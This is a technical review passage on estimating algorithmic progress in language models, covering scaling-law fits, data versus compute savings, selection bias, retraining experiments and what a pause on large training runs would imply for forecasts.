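The closest test of the vision result comes from language models. Ho and colleagues, including Erdil and Besiroglu, fitted a similar formula to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They found that compute requirements halved about every eight months (95% interval: about 5 to 14), close to the nine months for vision. But the split was reversed, with nearly all of the savings in data.

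### The vision method applied to text

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, and the usual score, perplexity, is e raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ho and colleagues collected perplexity scores on three standard test sets, two drawn from Wikipedia and the older Penn Treebank. As in the vision study, they kept at most three models per paper.

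Their formula has the same shape as the approximate one for vision, with the number of parameters, N, in place of compute:

loss ≈ A / (P × N)^α + B / (H × D)^β

P is the multiplier for better use of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training set, and H is the multiplier on data, as before. Compute comes in afterwards. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter (two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass), so

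training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Effective compute therefore grows with P × H, and the log rates of the two multipliers add. Using total compute as the formula's only input made the average squared error about 15 times as large on models left out of the fit. Such a formula gives the same result for a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens and a one-parameter model trained on 10²⁴ tokens.

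The last two columns below are calculated from the published coefficients.

| | Yearly coefficient | 95% interval | Exponent | Log rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of parameters | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 | 0.068 | 0.06 | 12 years |
| Use of data | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.90 | 9.2 months |
| Effective compute | | | | 0.96 | 8.7 months |

The published halving time of 8.4 months is the median over bootstrap refits, so it differs slightly from the 8.7 in the table. Ho and colleagues also did a cruder check that needs no formula, looking for later models that matched the scores of three well-known ones with less compute. This gave a similar range of halving times: 5.9 months at the level of GPT-2, 6.9 for Gopher and 14.9 for Megatron-LM.

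They also divided the gains between pairs of models with the Shapley value, as in vision. Here are five of their twelve pairs. The RNN and the LSTM are recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time.

| Pair | More parameters | More data | Better use of parameters | Better use of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| RNN (2012) to Transformer (2018) | 40.8% | 26.3% | 3.7% | 29.2% |
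| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 (2021) | 48.6% | 32.4% | 2.1% | 16.8% |
| LSTM (2016) to Transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 56.1% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

In every pair, better use of data contributed about 7 or 8 times as much as better use of parameters. In vision, compute-augmenting progress contributed 4 to 11 times as much as data-augmenting progress, an imbalance of about the same size in the opposite direction.

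### Only the total is well determined

Neither yearly coefficient is significantly different from zero. The two estimates are also negatively correlated, so refits that give a higher estimate of progress from parameters tend to give a lower one from data. A rise in either multiplier can explain the fall in loss over the years, so the models estimate total progress much more precisely than its split between parameters and data.

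Versions of the formula that omit one multiplier make this clearer. The table gives each version's average squared error on models not used in the fit, using the best of six strengths for the penalty on large coefficients.

| Progress allowed in | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Parameters and data | 0.0486 |
| Data only | 0.0487 |
| Parameters only | 0.0493 |
| Neither | 0.0631 |

Leaving out progress altogether makes the error 30% larger, which is good evidence that methods improved. But a formula that allows no progress in the use of data predicts only 1.4% worse than the main one, so the fit gives little reason to reject the view that progress in language models saved only parameters.

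The split also shifts when the researchers change other details. The rates and halving times below are calculated from each version's rounded coefficients.

| Version of the formula | Log rate, parameters | Log rate, data | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.06 | 0.90 | 8.7 months |
| With a constant that scaling can't reduce | 0.12 | 0.80 | 9.1 months |
| Allowing for similar models from the same paper | 0.34 | 0.52 | 9.7 months |
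| With a separate gain for transformers | −0.44 | 1.90 | 5.7 months |
| Counting repeated tokens as data | −0.51 | 3.13 | 3.2 months |

The data rate is higher than the parameter rate in all five versions, but it varies sixfold between them. In two versions the parameter rate is negative, which would mean that newer methods needed larger models to reach the same loss. All five versions use the same collection of models, so finding a higher data rate in each is weaker evidence than it looks.

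### The same invention can count as either saving

The two studies classify savings differently, so even a precise split for language models would not contradict the one for vision. A method that halves the text needed to train a model of a given size also halves the compute. Ho and colleagues' formula counts this as progress in data, even if the developer had plenty of text and only wanted to spend less on compute.

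Under the vision formula, the same kind of invention would often count as progress in compute. Batch normalization, for example, reduced the number of training steps. Image classifiers go through their training set many times, so fewer steps meant fewer passes over the same images. Large language models usually go through their text only about once, so a method that needs fewer steps also needs less text, and the saving counts as a saving in data.

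One of the alternative versions in the last table fits this explanation. When Ho and colleagues counted every token a model processed, including repeats, fewer passes counted as a saving in data, and the data rate rose from 0.90 to 3.13. The change of definition may not be the only reason for the rise, because that version also dropped about 90 models whose number of passes was unknown.

So both results could reflect the same development, in which newer models learned more from each training step. Whether this is called saving compute or saving data makes no difference to a developer who is short of compute, but it matters to one who has run out of text, because only some of the methods behind it still help when a model has to train on the same documents repeatedly.

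Some progress fits neither category. Newer language models take in longer stretches of text, which makes the next token easier to predict. Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that the longer inputs reduce the loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress does. Their formula has no term for input length, so their fit may count some of this effect under parameters or data.

Newer image classifiers rarely had better images to learn from, because ImageNet remained the standard, while developers of language models kept assembling new collections of text. Better text can therefore raise the multiplier H for language, even if the models learn no more efficiently than before.

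### Better text or better use of text

Ho and colleagues say that their method can't separate the gains from better training text from the gains from using text better. In a 2020 experiment they cite, researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3 on a fixed amount of text. When they included Wikipedia and other high-quality sources, its perplexity on the Wikipedia test fell from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that a typical year of algorithmic progress reduces perplexity by about 10%, so changing the text reduced it as much as three to four years of progress would. Much of that gain presumably came from training on text that resembled the test.

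The two kinds of improvement also have different effects when text is scarce. A better learning method gets more out of every document, while a stricter filter gets more out of every training token by discarding other documents. Filtering improves the data and saves compute, but it uses up the supply of raw text faster, so it may do nothing to relieve a shortage.

Estimates of the contribution from better text differ widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the gain from data selection at no more than 3-fold, based on other studies, but leaves it out of its total because the figure is too uncertain. The measured data savings, at a log rate of 0.90 per year, compound to about 20,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of three is only a ninth of that, so if both numbers were right, nearly all of the savings would have come from better use of text.

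Beren (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data contributed much more, but adds that new architectures and optimisers were starting to matter more by 2025 than between 2022 and 2024. Anson Ho, the first-named author on the 2024 study, has since moved towards this view. He writes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that most software progress might be due to better data, in which case "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name.

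A single multiplier may also be too simple to describe the effect of better text. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models on 23 versions of a text collection. They removed duplicates from some versions, filtered some by fixed rules and had a language model rewrite others. As the title indicates, these treatments change the scaling law. If they change its exponents, the value of better text depends on the size of the training run, and an estimate from small models can't simply be applied to large ones.

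### Combining old and new recipes with old and new text

The most direct way to separate the effects of model recipes and training data is to train new models on old text and old models on new text. Patel and Han did this at small scale in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in features such as the optimiser, normalisation and activation function. The first collection is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last is UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered selection from the web.

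The researchers trained models from scratch with budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each budget. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. For each recipe or text collection, they calculated how much less compute it needed to match the 2019 score. At the largest budget, the 2025 text collection reduced the compute requirement 12.0-fold, and the 2025 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

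The new recipe and the new text combined improved on the 2019 pair by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas independent gains would have given a 44-fold reduction. Adding the new recipe after the new text contributes a factor of only about 1.25, while adding the text after the recipe contributes about 4. Averaging over the two orders on a logarithmic scale, as the Shapley value does, gives a factor of 7.0 for text and 2.2 for recipes, so text still accounts for about 72% of the gain.

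Patel and Han conclude that recipe and text improvements are mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a text effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. That analysis used a smaller budget and trained each combination only once. But the gap between 44-fold and 15-fold suggests that the improvements overlap considerably, at least when measured in compute.

The choice of test probably explains some of the disagreement with the 3-fold estimate. In Patel and Han's results, the Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and program code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. They suggest that such material helps little with multiple-choice questions about English prose, and they expect tests of programming or problem-solving to give very different numbers. Some developers also build filters by training a classifier to recognise text that improves a model's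 performance. If they judge performance on tests like those in OLMES, newer collections will do well on OLMES partly by design.

A reader's comment below the article argues that perplexity would have been the proper measure. Patel and Han chose not to compare losses on a fixed text because their models were trained on different datasets, and a model whose training data resembled that text would have had an advantage. The Wikipedia example above shows that this happens in practice. Neither kind of test is a neutral measure of text quality, so any claim that data contributed most should name the test used.

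The experiment's small scale is a more serious limitation. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully selected text. A large model might do better with more text of lower average quality, particularly if strict filtering would force it to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. Many improvements in model recipes also help more at large scale, because they keep large training runs stable or make them fit into memory. These improvements have little visible effect at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experiment therefore probably understates how much better recipes contributed to the largest models, and may overstate how much better text contributed.

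The gain of 1.57-fold a year corresponds to a halving time of about 18 months, more than twice as long as Ho and colleagues' estimate. Patel and Han attribute the low rate partly to scale and partly to improvements they didn't test, including better tokenizers (programs that divide text into tokens), newly collected text and text written by other models. Most of their collections were selected from the same web archive, Common Crawl, and selecting from a fixed archive can improve the data only up to a limit.

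### Measuring savings in data directly

Dorner's 2021 study of reinforcement learning provides a clearer case of data-augmenting progress. Using published training curves from Atari video games and two collections of simulated movement tasks, it found that the experience a program needs halved every 5 to 18 months. According to Ho and colleagues, Dorner attributes the progress to methods such as reusing old experience, building a model of the environment, and setting the program extra prediction tasks. The programs generate their own experience, so better text or images can't explain the gain. But reusing experience and modelling the environment usually take additional computation, so halving the experience needed may not reduce the total computation used in training.

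In several language-model experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers held the training text fixed and increased compute. They did this because training compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. Kim and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that compute grows 4-fold a year and web text only 1.03-fold. The models they trained on 200 million tokens showed smaller data savings than the extrapolated 5.17-fold figure described earlier, but the savings were still substantial. One well-regularized model with 1.4 billion parameters performed as well as if it had been trained on 2.09 times as much text, and an average over five such models raised that to 3.75 times.

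A developer can replace an ensemble (a group of models whose predictions are averaged) with a single model. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model, the same size as each of them, on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. The saving therefore requires extra compute during training but not when the finished model is in use.

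They repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the saving stayed above fivefold at every dataset size. Their fitted curves suggest that it would persist with more text, but the largest models train on trillions of tokens, about a thousand times more than the experiments used.

Kim and colleagues reported a larger data saving, 17.5-fold, on mathematical text. They took a model that had already learned from general text and trained it on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. But the model trained on the full dataset used the original training settings. On the small dataset, better settings and repeated passes had raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8% without ensembling. Similar tuning might have raised the full-dataset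 model's score above the ensemble's.

| Experiment | Text | Method | Equivalent amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (2025) | 200 million tokens | One 1.4-billion-parameter model, strongly regularized | 2.09× |
| Kim and colleagues (2025) | 200 million tokens | Five 1.4-billion-parameter models | 3.75× |
| Kim and colleagues (2025) | 200 million tokens | Extrapolated to unlimited compute | 5.17× |
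| Kim and colleagues (2026) | 200 million tokens | 32 rewritten versions of each document | 1.48× |
| Kim and colleagues (2026) | 200 million tokens | Documents expanded with 32 explanations each | 1.80× |
| Q Labs (2026) | 100 million tokens | Ten 1.8-billion-parameter models | 10× |

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) reported the two gains from rewriting in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They had another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rewrite each of 164,000 web documents in the style of an encyclopedia article. With 32 versions of each document, the rewritten text came to about 3.7 billion tokens, about 18 times the original. The larger gain came from splitting each document into pieces, having Llama write an explanation of how each piece led to the next, and training on the expanded documents.

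Llama had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the 1.80-fold saving may come from knowledge outside the dataset. BiT-L's small number of labelled images per category raised the same problem in vision. Kim and colleagues think outside knowledge doesn't explain the whole gain, partly because more capable student models benefited more. A clean test would use a generator trained only on the same 200 million tokens, but a capable generator needs more text than that, and they considered training one too expensive.

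Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports the largest saving in the table. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on one billion tokens. Q Labs measured this itself, and the size of the saving depends on how well it tuned the standard model. A poorly tuned model needs more text to match the ensemble, which makes the saving look larger.

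*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of the baseline more carefully, also using 100 million tokens. The researchers, from Q Labs and two universities, first followed an earlier recipe for training on repeated text. Its loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and rose with larger compute budgets, partly because the recipe kept the same settings at every scale. To find out how the settings should change, they tested 110 combinations of dataset size, model size and number of passes through the data. They found, for example, that doubling the number of passes calls for about 1.6 times as much weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small.

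Better settings and ensembles lowered the loss to 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and to just under 3.20 at 10²⁰. The first improvement could be a saving in either compute or data, since both recipes had the same amount of each. But the old recipe never got below 3.35 with any amount of compute, so no compute multiplier could have brought it to 3.20. In the two-multiplier formula, only a rise in H can explain the lower loss. This is stronger evidence of data-augmenting progress than a fitted coefficient, and it doesn't depend on the models' publication dates.

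These experiments compare two ways of training, so they don't give a yearly rate. Some of the techniques behind the savings are also old. Researchers were already using ensembles, which average the predictions of several models, by 2000. Ensembles offered little to developers who could train one larger model on fresh text instead, but they became attractive when compute grew faster than the supply of text. A measured rise in H may therefore reflect text becoming scarcer relative to compute more than a new invention.

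Ensembles also reduce loss in vision. Baron and colleagues describe work from 2020 by Lobacheva and colleagues, who found that the loss of an ensemble of M image models follows approximately

loss = E + F / M^0.8

where E is the level that the loss approaches as the ensemble grows and F is the most that averaging can remove. An ensemble of eight therefore achieves about 81% of the possible reduction. Curves fitted to ensembles of up to four models predicted the loss of ensembles of 64 accurately. These results measure the reduction in loss but not how many more images a single model would need to match it, so they don't provide a value of H for vision.

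## Checking whether time or growing compute drives the trend

The statistical estimates for vision and language both assume that algorithms improve over time at a constant log rate r. This implies that in any given year, every developer has equally good algorithms, which give the same proportional savings in small and large training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months for language models. Agreement between these estimates doesn't test the assumption, because they measure how fast efficiency rose but don't show whether new inventions or larger budgets caused the rise.

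### When methods and budgets are related

Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the assumption, taken literally, would rule out one company having better algorithms than another in the same year. Whitfill therefore adds a term ε for how far a developer's methods are ahead of or behind the average for the year. Published data don't show ε, but developers have some idea of it from their own small experiments and may choose the size of their training runs accordingly, which would bias the fit.

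The derivation is simplest with data as the only input. Ho and colleagues' formula for language models then becomes

log loss = log B − β × log D − β × r × years − β × ε

The researcher fitting the formula can't see ε and has to leave it out. Let s be the yearly log growth of training sets, and let k be the average rise in ε when a developer uses e times as much data as is usual for the year. With many models, Whitfill's result in this notation is

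estimated exponent = β × (1 + k)

estimated rate of progress = (r − k × s) / (1 + k)

If k is positive, developers with better algorithms also use more data. The fit attributes the effect of both to data, so the exponent comes out too high. Because training sets grew over the years, the fit also attributes to data some of the yearly improvement that came from algorithms, so the estimated rate of progress is too low. If k is negative (but above −1), the estimate is too high.

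Whitfill gives reasons why k could be positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may have the best engineers, which would make k positive. But a company with better algorithms might lead the market with a modest training run and have no reason to pay for a bigger one, which would make k negative.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated results using the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection. The true log rate in the simulation was 0.45 a year, a halving time of 18 months. With a correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithm quality, the fit gave a rate of 0.165, or a halving time of 50 months. With a correlation of −0.5, it gave a rate of 0.93, or a halving time of nine months. Whitfill warns that the exact numbers depend on how much algorithm quality is assumed to vary within a year.

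Whitfill also makes a first guess at the real bias. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed put the exponent β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Dividing the same yearly coefficient by the larger exponent lengthens the halving time ninefold, from eight months to six years.

That guess goes too far, because selection would also change the yearly coefficient. To shrink an exponent from 0.37 to 0.04, k would have to be −0.89. With that value, the equations imply that algorithms got worse if training sets grew by more than about 12% a year, and the simulation results imply that training sets grew by about 160% a year. So most of the gap between the exponents must have another cause. One possible cause is that the experiments' formula includes a constant that scaling can't reduce, while Ho and colleagues' main formula doesn't.

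### Does the bias carry over to vision?

The vision estimate has the same structure, with compute in place of data. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula includes a random error for each network, but the fit treats that error as unrelated to compute. The table shows the true halving time that would produce a measured halving time of nine months, for several values of k. The calculation assumes that compute grew 4.1-fold a year, a published estimate for notable AI models in general.

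| k | Efficiency of methods in a model with ten times the usual compute for its year | True halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.8 times the average | 5.5 months |
| 0.10 | 1.3 times | 7 months |
| 0 | average | 9 months |
| −0.10 | 0.8 times | 12 months |
| −0.25 | 0.56 times | 24 months |

Even a weak relationship between a model's compute and the efficiency of its methods affects the estimated halving time. If models with ten times the usual compute used methods about a third less efficient than average, the true halving time would be the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured by retraining.

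In vision, k may be negative because researchers publish networks that are accurate, and accuracy can come from good methods or a lot of compute. Networks with neither rarely appear in papers, so published networks with less compute will tend to have better methods. The vision transformer that beat BiT-L with nearly 15 times less compute fits this pattern. On the other hand, large companies had both the biggest budgets and many of the best researchers, which would push k up.

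A series of networks trained with one method at several scales avoids the problem, because ε is the same for all of them. The BiT networks are such a series, but they can't show whether time or growing compute drives the trend. If k were −0.25, the true α_compute would be about 0.205 instead of 0.154. The formula would then predict 85.0% accuracy for BiT-M and 88.1% for BiT-L, about as close to the measured values as the original predictions.

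As remedies, Whitfill proposes assigning compute or algorithms at random in experiments, or finding something that changed developers' compute without affecting their algorithms. A chip shortage that hit some companies harder than others might work.

### Retraining language models at several scales

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised) reports experiments by researchers at MIT. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss on web text.

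| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each block of the network instead of after | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older way to adjust parameters | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding, a newer way to represent the order of tokens | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17× |
| Different schedules for the learning rate | under 1.05× |

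Together, the improvements saved less compute than their individual gains imply. Multiplying the individual gains since the first transformers gives a 3.55-fold saving, but a model with the old components needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the modern one. From an LSTM (a recurrent network) to the modern transformer, multiplying gives 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers suggest that an old component does worse in a modern network than among the parts it was designed for, so swapping components individually exaggerates what each one contributed. Their measurements of the combined gains are also imprecise. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes the 1.33 to 2.7 and the 7.9 to 5.9.

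They then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. After subtracting a constant of 1.9 that scaling can't reduce, the loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for modern transformers and C^(−0.067) for LSTMs, where C is training compute. When a transformer's compute rises tenfold, an LSTM's must therefore rise about 24-fold (10^(0.093/0.067)) to keep up, so the transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold. In the experiments, LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The fitted curves imply a ratio of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017.

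Most other changes showed no such growth. A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, and AdamW's advantage over SGD stayed roughly constant.

The researchers identified one more scale-dependent change, in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended enlarging the model about 5.4-fold and the text only 1.9-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. The MIT researchers assumed the 2022 formula was correct and calculated how much compute the 2020 advice would waste, but didn't test the change experimentally. The waste increases with scale in large runs, though it's unclear how many developers followed either rule.

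### Rebuilding eleven years of progress

The researchers extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 budget derived from the growth of compute among notable models. The top-performing models followed a steeper trend. The table's shares are calculated from the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
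| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| 2020 advice to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes with a constant gain | 2.6× | 12% |
| **All changes** | **3,360×** | |

The constant gains include a twofold saving for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. The twofold figure comes from other studies.

The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate for 2012 to 2023. It corresponds to a halving time of about 11 months instead of eight. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The study's first version, announced in *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, extrapolated to 2025 instead and reached a similar conclusion.

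On this account, much of the measured progress since 2017 came from using the transformer in ever larger runs. Because compute grew about 4.1-fold a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew every year, even without new inventions. This growth would appear as algorithmic progress in a formula with a steady yearly multiplier.

Small developers gained much less from algorithmic progress. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the researchers estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law. But this excludes better training text and tokenizers. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, including rough estimates for them brings the total to 76-fold, so it isn't certain that algorithms improved less than hardware, even at small scale.

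### How the reference model changes the answer

Scale dependence also means that the same series of models can show rapid progress or none, depending on the baseline. In the study's example, a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute but the same methods. The compute saving grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays twofold relative to an ordinary (dense) transformer.

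| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving relative to an LSTM | 100× | 163× | 266× | 433× |
| Saving relative to a dense transformer | 2× | 2× | 2× | 2× |

The starting value of 100 is invented. Both rows are correct. The developer would need 433 times as much compute to match the fourth model with an LSTM, but nobody planning a new model would use an LSTM. Someone deciding whether next year's methods will reduce the cost of training should compare them with this year's methods.

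The lower row is flat because the researchers assumed a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites two studies that found the gain is larger and grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. If either is right, the saving relative to a dense transformer would also grow with compute.

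In vision, the nine-month halving time is measured against 2012 methods. If some later inventions work better at scale, progress measured against, say, 2020 networks could be considerably slower.

### How far to trust the small experiments

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, using about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger, and extrapolating that far makes the result depend heavily on the difference between the two exponents. When the researchers changed that difference by 25% in each direction, keeping the curve fixed at its measured value for 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes Ho and colleagues' 22,000, so the experiments don't contradict the older estimate of the total. Scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout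 the range.

The LSTM's settings are a more serious concern, because researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers and nobody made a comparable effort for LSTMs. For example, a 2017 recipe included dropout, the random silencing of units, but removing it lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted curve for LSTMs, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times the compute. If other settings matter as much, and matter more at larger sizes, better tuning could narrow the difference between the exponents.

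Earlier studies disagree on whether architecture changes the exponent. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, work from 2017 and 2022 found little difference between architectures, while a 2021 study of speech models found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

The experiments also used the same text throughout, so they don't measure improvements in training data. Better data might account for the whole remaining 6.5-fold gap, since Patel and Han found that newer text alone reduced compute requirements 12-fold between 2019 and 2025. Its benefit may also depend on scale, possibly in the opposite direction. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering text helps small training runs but becomes harmful with enough compute.

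### The same test for image classifiers

The equivalent experiment in vision would be to train convolutional networks and vision transformers with a wide range of compute budgets and compare how quickly their errors fall as compute increases. If the transformers' errors fell faster, their advantage would grow with scale, and some of the yearly improvement in the 2022 estimate would come from larger budgets. The experiment would also have to vary the number of training images, because vision transformers depend more on large datasets.

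Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers outperformed convolutional networks when trained on 300 million images but not when trained on ImageNet alone, so the advantage depends on some kind of scale. But the number of images and the amount of compute changed together, so these results don't show which was responsible.

The comparison should also include older convolutional networks, because vision transformers appeared only in 2020 and can't explain the progress of the preceding eight years. The value of shortcut connections, which made very deep networks practical, may also depend on network size.

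A comment on the forum version of Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 summary, apparently by one of the two, supports the idea that algorithmic progress in vision depends on scale. It says that techniques for training larger models often do worse than older methods when scaled down, because researchers have little incentive to make new methods work on small budgets.

### Would progress continue without larger training runs?

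Other readers of that forum post argued about what the estimate implies for a pause in AI development. One pointed out that most proposals would stop only the largest training runs. This reader argued that even a permanent halt to larger runs would only about double the time until advanced AI arrives, because algorithms contribute roughly as much to progress as compute and data do, and researchers find better algorithms through many small experiments.

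Another commenter replied that the estimate divides past gains between algorithms and compute but isn't a causal model, so it doesn't show what would have happened to algorithms if compute had stopped growing. Researchers use compute to find out by trial and error which ideas work. The commenter claimed that shortcut connections dated back to 1989 or earlier but were of little use until computers became powerful enough.

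The first commenter answered that a pause on large runs wouldn't affect small experiments, and that computing would keep getting cheaper. Researchers had worked out Chinchilla scaling, for example, by extrapolating from small experiments. Another reply, apparently from one of the researchers behind the estimate, said that large experiments probably matter to some extent, so a pause would slow progress more than the first commenter thought, but that the question needed more systematic study.

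The MIT results give some support to both sides. Transformers were already about eight times as efficient as LSTMs at roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP, so researchers could have discovered this advantage without a large training run. But Kaplan and colleagues' scaling advice, which Chinchilla scaling replaced, was wrong partly because they had based it on small models.

If a pause capped the size of training runs, researchers could keep finding algorithmic improvements, but the gains would no longer grow with scale. Using figures from the study's first version, Forethought calculates that language-model algorithms improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Compute requirements therefore halved about every 7 months with growing compute and about every 13 months with constant compute.

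These rates make it possible to redo the first commenter's calculation. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and algorithmic progress halves compute requirements every 7 months, effective compute doubles 3.75 times a year. If a pause stops compute growth but doesn't slow algorithmic progress, reaching a fixed level of effective compute takes 2.2 times as long, close to the commenter's estimate. If the halving time also lengthens to 13 months, it takes about four times as long. Even 13 months may be too short, because nearly all the gain at constant compute came from the switch to transformers, and another invention of that size might not arrive during a pause.

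Forethought concludes that limits on training runs would work better than earlier estimates suggested. It thinks restricting research while compute keeps growing would work worse than those estimates suggested, because scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as budgets rise. For example, in 2026 even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. But past rates may be a poor guide to progress at constant compute, since today's much larger budgets may have made new kinds of improvement possible.

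DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, shows why real cases are hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that export controls limited the developer's access to advanced chips. The model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But the innovations that helped DeepSeek-V3 most work best at large scale, so the model isn't clear evidence that algorithms can improve rapidly when compute is limited.

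The vision estimate can't resolve the dispute either, because its formula assumes that better algorithms can fully substitute for compute. In the forum discussion, a commenter, again apparently one of the researchers, explained that this assumption didn't come from the data. Developers tend to use compute and algorithms in similar proportions, and within that range a formula in which each input needs the other would fit about equally well. The commenter cautioned against applying the estimate to unusual combinations of the two. A long pause would produce such a combination, because new algorithms would run on old amounts of compute.

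## Using a halving time in a forecast

With a halving time of T months, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 2^(t/T) over t months. Choosing T is the hard part of a forecast, because recent estimates for language models range from two months to a year and don't all measure the same thing.

### Estimates for language models from 2025 and 2026

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. No single benchmark covers a long period, because models soon get nearly every question right. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fitting a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. This puts models that never took the same test on one scale. They then assumed that

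capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data.

To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. Models within a generation share a training recipe, so this avoids confusing the effect of compute with that of better methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose 0.297 a year, so the compute requirement fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

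That figure depends heavily on the 12 Llama models used to estimate k. The first two generations imply yearly factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Their full range for the yearly factor is 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much faster progress. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Its researcher Aaron Scher used scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, Scher tracked the least training compute that any model had needed to reach it between 2023 and 2025, and fitted a line to the successive records. The median fall in required compute across the levels was 16-fold a year. A logarithmic average with subjective weights for the levels gave about 60-fold.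 Scher's overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

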